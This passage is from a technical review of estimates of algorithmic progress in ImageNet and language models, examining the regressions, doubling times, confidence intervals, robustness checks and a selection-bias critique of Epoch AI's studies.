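The difference is smaller for pairs of later networks. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute-saving inventions may have become less important because compute budgets grew so fast. But the formula would produce this pattern whatever researchers invented, because α_year is the same in every year. For AlexNet, σ(C) is 0.71, so a larger effective compute budget can improve accuracy a great deal. With the methods of 2022 and a thousand times AlexNet's compute, σ(C) is 0.97, so a further increase can improve accuracy only a little.

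The finding also depends on what counts as data. Most of the gain that Hernandez and Brown measured came from a fall in the number of epochs, which they call "data efficiency". Erdil and Besiroglu count the images in the training set, regardless of how many times the network trains on them. A network that needs fewer passes over the same images therefore uses less compute but the same amount of data, so most of Hernandez and Brown's "data efficiency" would appear as compute savings in Erdil and Besiroglu's regression.

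### Why the estimate is faster than 16 months

Erdil and Besiroglu attribute Hernandez and Brown's finding of slower progress to the use of AlexNet's low accuracy as the target and to modern software libraries that also help rebuilt old networks, but neither factor explains much of the gap.

Their own halving times for fixed targets, which are under eight months even at 60% accuracy, almost certainly come from the regression. With the training set held at AlexNet's size, the coefficients give 7.7, 7.4 and 6.7 months for targets of 60%, 70% and 80%, almost exactly the published values. They are shorter than 8.1 months because savings in data also help a network reach a fixed accuracy. So if the regression is right, a study that used AlexNet's accuracy as its target should have found a halving time of under eight months, and the actual result was 16. (When the paper discusses this target, it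 gives AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7%, which is the error rate.)

Because both studies count operations, faster libraries should have little direct effect on either result. Faster libraries could still have affected the regression through errors in the compute estimates. When Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a network's compute from its training time, they often assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. If better libraries raised this share over the years, later networks used more compute than estimated, and the regression would count the difference as algorithmic progress, making the nine-month figure too short. The error is probably limited, because they estimated compute mainly by counting operations.

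Modern software also does not seem to have inflated AlexNet's performance. The AlexNet that Hernandez and Brown trained reached a top-5 accuracy of 79%, compared with 83% in the original paper, although the original researchers may have cropped the test images differently.

The choice of networks may matter more. Hernandez and Brown followed only the network that needed the least training compute at each date, whereas Epoch's regression uses the final accuracy of published networks, most of which were designed to improve accuracy rather than to save compute. Thompson and colleagues also used final accuracies in their regression, and their doubling time of about 11 months is closer to Epoch's nine months than to Hernandez and Brown's 16, though their cruder measure of compute weakens the comparison.

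Chance could also explain the whole gap. An α_year of 0.08 would give a doubling time of 16 months, and the interval for α_year runs from 0.028 to 0.212. In a note to their summary, Erdil and Besiroglu call the two results consistent because 16 months lies well inside their interval of 4 to 25 months.

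## The language-model regression

Ho and colleagues applied the ImageNet study's approach to the published perplexities of language models. The first version of their paper, from March 2024, gave the well-known estimate of about eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14. They rechecked the data and corrected errors before publishing the paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and their main estimate fell from 8.4 months to 6.1.

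### The data

The study draws on about 410 language models from 226 papers, including 25 models that Ho and his co-authors tested themselves. Each model has a perplexity score on at least one of three standard texts. Penn Treebank, the oldest, is a small collection of newspaper text. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 come from Wikipedia articles rated Good or Featured. According to Salesforce's *The WikiText Long Term Dependency Language Modeling Dataset*, WikiText-2 is more than twice as large as Penn Treebank, and WikiText-103 is more than 110 times as large. The two WikiText collections share test articles, but WikiText-103 has far more training text and a much larger vocabulary.

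Researchers reported perplexity on these texts for many years, so models from different years can be compared. For example, NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of benchmark results, includes two networks with 24 million parameters each. AWD-LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank in 2017, and Transformer-XL reached 54.5 a year later. The difference must come from the method, since the networks have the same size and training text. The regression estimates the average of many such differences, after adjusting for the larger size of most later models.

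The regression requires four facts about each model: its perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. Where a paper gave no parameter count, the researchers took it from an earlier model of the same design or calculated it from the sizes of the layers. According to an appendix, 370 models had all four facts, but the main text gives the number available for analysis as about 231. Of these, 103 are transformers. Most of the others are recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

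Ho and colleagues excluded some kinds of model because they expected those models to scale differently. They left out models that look up passages in a database while predicting (retrieval), models that keep a cache of recent text, and models that learn from the outputs of another model (distillation). They also left out networks compressed or pruned after training, and designs found by automated search. They did not count improvements made after pretraining either.

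The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper. Without this limit, a few papers would have had a large influence. The paper on OPT, a family of models from Meta, had supplied 14 models. Models from the same paper share a method and much of their training, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

Most of the models are small by current standards. Among those with known training compute, nine in ten used less than about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of what Chinchilla used. When Ho and colleagues sorted their models for the published version, they found that about 85% had trained on the benchmark's training text, which gave them an advantage on the test. Another 13% or so had trained on both the training text and the test text, which may have lowered their perplexity without making them better models.

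### The formula

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D with effective quantities that grow exponentially over time:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication date in years, including fractions of a year, and Y₀ is a reference date. If β′ is 0.7, for example, text goes about twice as far each year, because e^0.7 is about 2. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives:

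L = E + (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year(Y − Y₀))

The exponents α and β are now called α_param and β_data. The new coefficient α_year is α_param × α′, and β_year is β_data × β′. Each of the two error terms therefore shrinks by a constant percentage a year, even if models stay the same size and train on the same amount of text.

Like the ImageNet regression, this regression uses the date to represent everything about the method. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that, taken literally, this would mean no company could have better algorithms than another in the same year.

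The preferred version of the formula differs in two ways. It drops the irreducible loss E, because the data were too noisy to estimate it. It also gives each of the three benchmarks its own A and B, since the same model will find some texts harder to predict than others. The exponents and yearly coefficients are the same for all three. These are the main estimates from the first version of the paper, with WikiText-103 as the baseline:

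| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α_const | Starting level of the parameter term (logarithm) | 0.913 | 0.000 to 1.208 |
| α_year | Yearly progress in using parameters | 0.004 | −0.058 to 0.032 |
| α_param | Effect of more parameters | 0.068 | 0.045 to 0.127 |
| β_const | Starting level of the data term (logarithm) | 0.771 | 0.233 to 1.293 |
| β_year | Yearly progress in using data | 0.036 | −0.002 to 0.080 |
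| β_data | Effect of more data | 0.040 | 0.023 to 0.062 |

The fit measures N and D in multiples of N₀ and D₀, minimum values from the data. With the methods of the reference year, a model with 1,000 times N₀ parameters and 1,000 times D₀ text has a parameter term of e^0.913 × 1000^(−0.068), or 1.56, and a data term of e^0.771 × 1000^(−0.040), or 1.64. The predicted loss is their sum, 3.20, which is a perplexity of about 24. Ten years of progress would lower the two terms to 1.50 and 1.14, for a loss of 2.64 and a perplexity of 14.

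As in the ImageNet regression, D is the size of the training set, regardless of how many passes the model makes through it. But this formula does not include training compute, so the regression does not account for the compute saved when a method needs fewer passes. Compute is estimated only afterwards, using the rule C ≈ 6ND, which gives the compute for a single pass through a training set of size D. Some of the papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes.

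The exponents are surprisingly small. In the original scaling law with corrected constants, α and β are 0.348 and 0.366, five and nine times the values here. Ho and colleagues suggest that the range of the data explains the gap. Between about 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, where most of their models lie, their curve has a similar slope to Hoffmann and colleagues' curve, and the two diverge only outside this range. Whitfill sees the gap as a possible sign of bias, which would matter because the doubling time is calculated directly using both exponents.

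### From the coefficients to a doubling time

The doubling times for effective data, T_D, and effective parameters, T_N, have the same form as the doubling time in the ImageNet regression:

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

T_N = ln 2 × α_param / α_year

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. Doubling times are inversely proportional to growth rates, which gives the doubling time for effective compute:

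T_C = (1/T_N + 1/T_D)^(−1)

With the estimates in the table, effective parameters grow at 0.004/0.068, or 0.06 a year, and effective data at 0.036/0.040, or 0.90 a year. The rates sum to 0.96, which gives a doubling time of ln 2/0.96, or 0.72 years (about 8.7 months). On their own, effective parameters would take almost twelve years to double and effective data about nine months.

The reported doubling time of 8.4 months is the median over 100 bootstrap samples, which also give the 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Doubling every 8.4 months is equivalent to growing by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

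On these point estimates, nearly all the progress comes from using text more efficiently. But the evidence for that is weak, because the intervals for α_year and β_year both include zero. In the bootstrap samples, a high estimate of one goes with a low estimate of the other. The regression can fit the improvement over time by shrinking either the parameter term or the data term, and the two options fit almost equally well. Their combined effect is estimated much more precisely, so Ho and colleagues report a doubling time for compute with some confidence but not for parameters or data separately.

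As in the ImageNet regression, a small exponent makes the doubling time short. A year of progress shrinks the data term by only about 3.5%, but achieving the same reduction with more data would take about 2.5 times as much text. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year's progress reduces perplexity by around 10%.

### A second route to the number

The calculation above matches the two terms of the loss one at a time. In the earlier example, the methods of the reference year would need 1.8 times the parameters and 8,100 times the text to bring each term down to its level after ten years, or 14,600 times the compute. But the loss depends only on the sum of the two terms, and a developer could perhaps reach the same sum with less compute by using a larger model and less text.

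For this reason, the paper also calculates the doubling time assuming that developers divide their compute optimally. It finds the values of N and D that give the lowest loss for a compute budget C, then does the same for a budget of 2C. The difference between the two losses is the reduction from doubling compute. The doubling time is how long algorithmic progress would take to lower the loss by the same amount.

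With the coefficients in the table and a budget a million times 6N₀D₀, the lowest possible loss on WikiText-103 is 3.111. Doubling the budget lowers it to 3.057. Algorithmic progress alone would take about 8.7 months to achieve the same reduction, which matches the earlier result. Across the bootstrap samples, the paper reports a median of 8.6 months and an interval of 4.5 to 14.5 months.

The two routes had to agree closely, so the second adds little independent support. If N and D are always at their optimal values, the lowest achievable loss is proportional to

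e^(−s × g × (Y − Y₀)) × C^(−s)

where s is α_param × β_data / (α_param + β_data) and g is α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data. One year of progress then has exactly the same effect as multiplying compute by e^g, and g is the growth rate from the first route. The small difference between 8.4 and 8.6 months arises partly because the paper's second step holds N and D fixed while time passes.

The agreement depends on the optimal split. The model in the example had a thousand times the minimum of both parameters and text. That split is not optimal under the fitted formula, and it gets worse each year as a given amount of text becomes more effective. With an optimal split, the old methods could match the model's loss after ten years with less than 700 times the original compute, instead of 14,600 times. Real models often had unbalanced splits too, with the ratio of parameters to text varying by more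 than five orders of magnitude across the data set. The doubling time therefore describes well-balanced runs, but Ho and his co-authors warn that their coefficients are too unreliable to show which split is well balanced.

### Choosing among 90 specifications

The preferred formula is one of fifteen that Ho and colleagues compared. Some formulas allow progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data. Others give each benchmark its own exponents or its own rate of progress, or give transformers different exponents from other designs. The researchers fitted each formula with six strengths of a penalty on large coefficients, for about 90 combinations.

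They ranked the combinations by leave-one-out cross-validation, the method Erdil and Besiroglu had used to choose their priors. The score is the average squared error in predicting a language model left out of the fit. The table shows the best score across the six penalties for each of several specifications, in both versions of the paper. The last two rows are specifications added for comparison only.

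| Specification | Error, first version | Error, published version |
|---|---|---|
| 7: separate A and B for each benchmark, one rate of progress | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 10: also a separate rate of progress for each benchmark | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 13: separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| 14: progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| 16: no progress at all | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
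| 18: total compute in place of parameters and data | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

An average squared error of 0.0486 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in loss, or roughly 25% in perplexity. That is more than the effect of two years of progress, so comparing any two models is weak evidence of the trend.

Specification 10 had the lowest cross-validation error in the first version, but by a negligible margin. Ho and colleagues preferred specification 7 because it has fewer coefficients and yields a single rate of progress instead of one for each benchmark. This was a reasonable choice on the original scores, but the corrected data weaken the case for it. In the published table, specification 10 has a clear lead, and ten of the fourteen alternatives score better than specification 7. The differences are still small, and specification 7 still has the advantage of yielding a single rate.

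In both versions, the specification without algorithmic progress does worse than nearly all of those that include it. So the publication date helps to predict a model's loss even when the model's size and training text are known.

#### Why not use compute directly?

Specification 18 is the simplest way to estimate a compute saving, since it relates the loss to total compute and the date and ignores the split between parameters and data. It produced a doubling time of one to five months, which Ho and colleagues rejected as implausible.

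Their main objection is that parameters and data cannot replace each other without limit. Under specification 18, a model with a single parameter trained on 10^24 tokens would perform as well as one with a trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, because 6ND is the same for both. No one trains models as extreme as the first, but the problem matters in practice because real models vary widely in how they split compute between parameters and data.

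The fitted exponent on compute was also tiny, at 0.004, so doubling the compute lowers the fitted error term by only 0.3%. Even slow improvement over time therefore looks like an enormous reduction in the compute needed. The exponent is probably so low because models trained with the same compute have very different losses when that compute is split very differently between model size and training data, which makes compute look less useful than it is.

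In the first version, cross-validation strongly supported the decision, because the rejected specification's error was about fifteen times that of specification 7. In the published version, its error is 0.0554, less than a fifth higher than specification 7's and lower than that of the specification with no progress. The text still describes the rejected specification's predictions as far worse than those of any alternative, which the new table contradicts. The theoretical objection is still good, but the decision affects the result because the rejected specification implied much faster progress.

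#### Changing exponents

If better methods changed the exponents, the saving in compute would depend on the size of the training run. Specification 14 allows only this kind of progress, by adding a multiple of log Y to each exponent. In the first version, it predicted unseen models no better than the specification with no progress, and the estimated changes in the exponents were close to zero. Specification 15 allows both kinds of progress, and the ordinary yearly shrinkage accounted for most of its gain. Ho and colleagues concluded that any progress through changing exponents was negligible.

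This test may have had little chance of finding an effect. The paper defines Y as the year. If that means the calendar year, log Y rises by only about 0.005 between 2012 and 2023, so the exponents could hardly change unless their coefficients were very large, and the penalty discourages large coefficients.

Specification 13 tests the idea differently, by giving transformers their own exponents. It scored slightly worse than specification 7 in the paper's first version but better in the published one, although the published text still says that specification 7 outperforms it. The question matters because Gundlach and colleagues later found in training experiments that algorithmic gains depend heavily on compute scale.

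### Direct comparisons

The first version of the paper also includes a check that needs no scaling law. It takes a well-known model, finds later models with about the same perplexity, and fits a line to the logarithm of their training compute over time. The slope of the line gives a halving time.

| Reference model | Range of losses compared | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (Nvidia, 2019) | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 months |
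| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 months |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 months |

The regression's estimate of 8.4 months falls between the shortest and longest of the three results. The longest is 2.5 times the shortest. The difficulty of the target can't explain much of this difference, because the ranges for Megatron-LM and GPT-2 overlap. The small number of models in each comparison is a more likely reason.

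After correcting the data, Ho and colleagues dropped the comparisons with GPT-2 and Gopher. The result for Megatron-LM became 11.7 months, and a new comparison with ALiBi, a transformer with a different way of tracking word order, gave 16.6 months. Each regression line was fitted to only six or seven models.

Both new results are slower than the published regression implies. Its preferred specification has a median of 6.1 months and a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Both comparisons fall outside that interval, one narrowly. Ho and colleagues describe them as consistent with their results by using a wider interval, 1.7 to 22.5 months, which combines many specifications. They put little weight on direct comparisons because these depend on the choice of reference model and have so little data. That is fair, but it also means that no method independent of the scaling law closely supports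 the preferred estimate.

### A test for acceleration

Like the ImageNet regression, this one assumes a constant rate of progress, but Ho and colleagues also tested for a single change in the rate. They added a variable equal to 0 for models published before a cutoff and 1 for later ones, which allowed a different doubling time in each period. They repeated the test with cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020.

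For every cutoff, the median doubling time was shorter in the later period. The difference was usually small and was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff. A lasting acceleration around that time should also have produced a pronounced difference for the 2016 and 2018 cutoffs, since most models fall on the same side of all three. The data before 2017 are sparse, so a few early models could strongly affect the result.

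Ho and colleagues find no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but add that the test has too little statistical power to rule out a weaker one. The five results come from almost the same data, so they are not five separate pieces of evidence.

The test also bears on whether progress slowed. With a cutoff of 2018, just after the transformer was introduced, progress appears slightly faster in the later period. The study finds that algorithms account for a smaller share of the improvement between later models than between earlier ones, but Besiroglu told MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, that this does not necessarily mean algorithmic innovation has slowed. The paper's preferred explanation is that developers began to increase training compute much faster, so algorithms contributed a smaller part of a larger total.

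## Why the intervals are wide and what bias they leave out

The first version of the language-model study gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time. The compute needed for a given performance falls 6.3-fold each year at the fast end and 1.8-fold at the slow end. Over nine years, these rates compound to gains of about 17 million-fold and about 190-fold, while the central estimate of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold. The ImageNet interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months is wider, with a nine-year gain of between 19-fold and 1.4 billion-fold.

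Even the slow end of the language interval is faster than Moore's law, while the slow end of the ImageNet interval is slightly slower. The nine-year totals are much less certain than the yearly rates. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. This is not surprising, since early researchers probably never trained language models with very large amounts of compute, but it means the long extrapolations have not been checked directly.

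### What the intervals measure

Both intervals come from the bootstrap and contain the middle 95% of the doubling times from the resampled data sets. They measure how much the estimated doubling time depends on which models happened to be in the data, assuming the formula is right. An error that affects every resampled data set in the same way, such as a wrong formula, shifts the whole interval without necessarily widening it.

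Both formulas assume a constant rate of progress, so each interval reflects uncertainty about a single long-run average, not variation between fast and slow years.

The ends of the intervals are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Ho and colleagues based their main results on 100 resampled data sets, so each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme samples. In the ImageNet paper, Erdil and Besiroglu put the yearly growth of effective compute at between 24.6% and 215.2% on a logarithmic scale, which converts to a doubling time of 3.9 to 33.8 months. Their stated interval is 3.55 to 25.4 months, though the two ranges describe the same quantity and should agree. Resampling may be the cause here too, if the two ranges came from separate rounds.

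### Several good fits to the ImageNet data

The ImageNet data included so few networks that Erdil and Besiroglu often found very different sets of coefficients that fitted almost equally well. The likelihood had several local maxima that were far apart but similar in height.

This makes the usual standard errors unreliable, because they describe the uncertainty around one best fit and ignore the others. The bootstrap can reveal the problem, since a slightly different data set may favour a distant fit. Depending on the formula, this happened in 2–5% of the resampled data sets. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% of the results at each end, so results this rare may fall just inside or just outside it.

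The prior distributions were meant to prevent such jumps, and Erdil and Besiroglu report that they did. Even so, the bootstrap distributions were highly skewed, and some had more than one peak, so the standard error of 0.045 on the yearly coefficient does not mean that values above and below the estimate are equally likely. The coefficients also depend on one another, so combining the ends of their separate intervals would give the wrong range for the doubling time.

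### Compute and time rise together

In the language data, later models tend to have both better methods and more compute. Ho and colleagues give this correlation as one reason the two contributions are hard to separate. Many papers also omit the model's size or test the model on a different benchmark.

A simplified example shows how much uncertainty the correlation can create. Suppose the loss is proportional to (compute × efficiency)^(−s), where s is the scaling exponent. Let c be the yearly growth of compute and g the yearly growth of efficiency, both in natural logarithms. The logarithm of the loss then falls by s × (c + g) each year. Suppose this fall is 0.10, or just under 10%, and compute grows fourfold a year, so that c is 1.39. (The real figure for notable AI models is 4.1-fold, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite.)

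| Exponent s | Yearly fall due to compute | Yearly fall left for algorithms | Implied gain from algorithms in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.069 | 0.031 | 1.8× |
| 0.04 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 3.0× |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 0.058 | 7.0× |

All three rows describe the same overall trend. The only way to tell which exponent is right is to compare models from the same year that used different amounts of compute, and that comparison is noisy because the models also differ in their methods and tests. Between the last two rows, a change of 0.01 in the exponent more than doubles the yearly gain.

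The language regression also divides algorithmic progress between parameters and data imprecisely, because its two yearly coefficients tend to offset each other. Neither coefficient is statistically significant on its own, but their sum was positive in 95.2% of the 1,000 bootstrap samples that Ho and colleagues plotted.

That is weaker support than it may seem, since a two-sided 95% interval excludes zero only if at least 97.5% of the samples are on one side. But the doubling-time calculation first divides each yearly coefficient by its scaling exponent instead of using the simple sum, and the resulting interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months excludes zero progress.

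In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho recalls that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes made parameters, instead of data, account for most of the gain. The overall compute saving changed much less.

### The robustness checks

Ho and colleagues tested whether other reasonable choices would change the result. These are the results from the first version of the paper:

| Check | Median doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
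|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Ten best specifications pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 |
| Vocabulary size included | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Correlation within papers included | 8.1 | 2.9 to 13.8 |
| Tokens seen, unknown cases counted as one pass | 9.1 | 4.8 to 16.9 |
| Tokens seen, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 | 1.4 to 20.9 |
| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown cases counted as one pass | 9.2 | 4.8 to 18.1 |
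| Tokens seen with diminishing returns, unknown cases dropped | 5.7 | 1.7 to 28.0 |
| Non-transformers only | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 |

Most of the medians are between 7.8 and 9.2 months, so the central estimate does not depend on one arbitrary choice. But the checks reuse the same models and nearly the same formula, so they are far from independent. Pooling the ten best specifications accounts for some of the uncertainty about the formula itself, and moves the fast end of the interval from 4.5 months to 1.5, or from a 6.3-fold gain each year to a 256-fold one.

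Some of the checks change little by design. When Ho and colleagues allowed for irreducible loss, the fit put it at almost exactly zero for WikiText-103. Real text is not fully predictable, so the data probably could not reveal the irreducible loss. The formula was then nearly the same as before, and so was the doubling time.

#### What counts as training data

The main estimate uses the size of the training set. An alternative uses the number of tokens seen, which counts a text again each time the model trains on it. Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which repeating text has diminishing returns, since other researchers had found that it helps much less after about four passes.

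Ho and colleagues did not know the number of passes for around 90 models. When they assumed a single pass for these models, the median was close to the main estimate. When they dropped the models, it fell to 3.5 or 5.7 months. They call their result robust because the intervals overlap, but intervals this wide would overlap even if the definition mattered a lot. Assuming one pass also leaves those 90 models as they were in the main estimate, which makes a similar result more likely. Dropping them is a stronger test of the definition, but it also changes the sample, so the shorter medians could come from either the definition or the sample.

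#### Tokenisation and other differences between tests

Perplexity depends partly on how researchers split text into tokens. Switching one older network from whole words to word fragments cut its perplexity by about 30% with no other change to the design. If perplexity falls 10% a year, that equals more than three years of progress. Many developers made this switch around the time of the first GPT models, so the switch could make progress look faster than it was.

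To test for this, Ho and colleagues added a term for vocabulary size, and the median estimate barely changed. But most models tested on the same benchmark have similar vocabularies: about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. The formula already had separate constants for each benchmark, so the new term had little variation left to explain.

Other details can matter just as much. Undoing some of WikiText-103's text formatting improved perplexity by about 10% in one case. In another, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data lowered a model's perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues also roughly estimated that longer contexts, which let a model take more of the preceding text into account, could reduce loss each year by 10–60% as much as algorithmic progress does. Longer contexts are arguably a form of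 algorithmic progress themselves.

Random differences in testing mostly add noise and widen the interval. But if testing became more favourable over time, the regression would count the change as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues consider a 10% fall in perplexity every year too large for testing changes to explain. That is a good argument against testing as the main cause, but a few one-off changes in testing could still account for several years of the measured trend.

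#### Models from the same paper

The main estimate uses at most three models from each paper. As a check, Ho and colleagues kept all the models and estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from the same paper. They also resampled whole papers instead of single models. The median was 8.1 months, and the fast end of the interval moved from 4.5 to 2.9 months.

#### Non-transformers

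To test whether the transformer had produced most of the measured progress, Ho and colleagues excluded transformers, which removed nearly half of the data. If it had, the remaining models should have shown much slower progress. The median estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the result is not statistically significant.

A negative doubling time means that methods became worse. Zero progress corresponds to an infinite doubling time, so the range from −30.6 to 34.8 months is also misleading. Taken literally, it includes extremely fast improvement and extremely fast decline but excludes zero progress. We therefore can't tell from this check whether progress without transformers was fast or slow.

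### The revised interval

The published version of the paper has a wider interval for the overall result. Its abstract gives a halving time of about eight months, with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. In the main text, pooling many specifications gives a median halving time of 7.5 months and a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

Ho's essay gives the same study's estimate as threefold a year, with an interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which corresponds to halving times of 22 months and 2 months. Ho discloses in a note that the economist Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, which did not change the numbers very much. The wider interval comes from a calculation with updated data, but the central estimate is the original one.

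The fast end of this interval, 64-fold a year, is not believable as a long-run average. Over nine years it would compound to a gain of about 2 × 10^16, so a model that took 10^17 FLOP to train in 2014 would need only about six operations in 2023. Ho and colleagues say in a footnote that there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest doubling times, which they report for transparency. The slow end, about 1.5-fold a year, is much easier to believe.

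### Selection bias

None of these intervals account for another possible error, which Whitfill describes in a 2025 note. The regression doesn't measure how good each developer's methods are compared with other developers' methods in the same year. If developers with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less, the regression mixes the effect of better methods with the effect of compute. Whitfill expects some relationship between the two because developers choose their compute after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments.

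The simplified example above can show the size of the error. Let t be time in years, and let e be a developer's lead or lag in the logarithm of efficiency, compared with the average for that year. Let u be the difference between the logarithm of its compute and that year's average. Then:

ln L = constant − s × (ln C + g × t + e)

ln C = constant + c × t + u

Now suppose that e is, on average, ρ × u. If ρ is 0.2, a developer with ten times the compute of another in the same year has methods that are about 1.6 times as efficient. If ρ is −0.2, its methods are only about 0.63 times as efficient. Since u is ln C − c × t apart from a constant, substituting it into the formula for the loss gives:

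ln L = constant − s(1 + ρ) × ln C − s(g − ρc) × t + noise

A regression on compute and date therefore finds an effect of s(1 + ρ) for compute and s(g − ρc) for each year. Dividing the yearly effect by the compute effect gives the estimated growth of efficiency:

estimated g = (g − ρc) / (1 + ρ)

If ρ is positive, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low because some of the benefit of good methods is attributed to compute. If ρ is negative, the estimate is too high because extra compute looks less useful than it is. The table assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. Its last column works backward from an estimate close to the published 8.4 months.

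| ρ | Estimate if the true gain is 2.8× a year | True gain if the estimate is 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9× | 4.3× |
| 0 | 2.8× | 2.7× |
| −0.2 | 5.1× | 1.7× |

The estimates of 1.9 and 5.1 correspond to doubling times of about 13 and 5 months, so a modest positive or negative ρ can shift the result nearly as far as the ends of the original 95% interval. Collecting more data of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing this bias.

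#### Whitfill's proof and simulation

Whitfill proves the same result for the amount of training text instead of compute. To keep the algebra simple, the proof assumes a model with unlimited parameters and no irreducible loss. The bias is then −(g + c) × Cov/(Var + Cov), where Cov is the covariance between the logarithm of text and the developer's lead in efficiency, and Var is the variance of the logarithm of text after removing its trend over time. Since ρ is Cov/Var, the bias equals −(g + c) × ρ/(1 + ρ), which is the difference between the estimated and true g in the formula above. The result requires ρ to be greater than −1, because otherwise the regression would find that more text made models no better or made them worse.

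Whitfill also ran a simulation using the real training-set sizes and publication dates from Ho and colleagues' data. The simulation set the true rate of progress at 45% a year and gave each model a random lead or lag in efficiency. The correlation between this lead and the logarithm of training-set size varied from −1 to 1, with 1,000 runs for each value. The regression estimated progress at only 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5.

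Both results fit the formula if ρ is about 0.25 in one case and −0.25 in the other, and if training sets grew about 2.6-fold a year. Whitfill warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, because they depend on how much efficiency varies between developers, which is an assumption in the simulation.

#### Which direction is more likely?

ρ could plausibly be positive or negative. Companies with the largest training sets may also have the best engineers and know the most about algorithms, which would make ρ positive. But a company with better methods can stay ahead with less text, which would make ρ negative. In Whitfill's hypothetical example, Anthropic has much better methods than xAI and wants only to release the leading model, so it has no reason to scale up as far as xAI does.

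The differences in efficiency are large enough to matter. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. Some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as the small developers used for comparison. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjustment for release period.

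These figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the selection would have to be. In the same data, models at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. If efficiency and compute are both roughly normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, a correlation of only about 0.3 between them would give a ρ of 0.2. But the spread in efficiency probably also reflects differences in fine-tuning and specialisation, as well as noise in the test scores, so the spread due to pretraining methods may be smaller.

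Mertens and colleagues also found that developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which would suggest a negative ρ, but the relationship was imprecise and not statistically significant. Differences between models from the same developer can't determine the sign of ρ either, because this kind of regression makes the unexplained part of performance uncorrelated with compute by construction.

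Random errors in the compute figures have the same effect as a negative ρ because they make extra compute appear less useful than it is. If error accounts for a tenth of the variation in recorded compute within a year, the effect is the same as that of a ρ of −0.1, and a true gain of 2.8-fold a year would look like 3.7-fold. This matters for both Epoch studies because the researchers had to reconstruct many of the inputs from incomplete information.

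#### Could the estimate be nine times too high?

Whitfill argues that the language estimate may be much too high because the regression's exponent on training data is 0.04, while experiments that held the algorithm fixed found about 0.37. Using 0.37 would make the estimated rate of progress from data about nine times smaller. If the overall rate fell by the same factor, the doubling time would lengthen from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the gain would be only about 12% a year.

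Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. His formulas suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. Reducing an exponent of 0.37 to 0.04 would take a ρ of about −0.89, which would also inflate the yearly coefficient. The ninefold correction leaves that coefficient unchanged. If training sets grew about 2.6-fold a year, correcting both numbers would imply that methods got worse, with the amount of text needed for the same result roughly doubling each year.

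Such a decline is implausible, so much of the gap must have another cause, perhaps the limited range of compute in the data. The gap is still a reason to think the fitted exponents may be wrong, but nine is not a reliable correction factor.

### Ho's response

In his essay, Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and agrees that the assumption of equal software quality across companies is clearly false. He still thinks there is a decent case that efficiency improves several-fold each year.

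One of Ho's reasons is that different methods, including those used in the work on computer vision, all point to rapid progress. This agreement offers limited reassurance because Whitfill's objection applies to nearly every estimate based on existing models. If better-equipped developers consistently had better or worse methods, several studies could be wrong in the same direction. Ho also cites figures from AI companies, but the one he attributes to Anthropic is an informal estimate with no stated reasoning.

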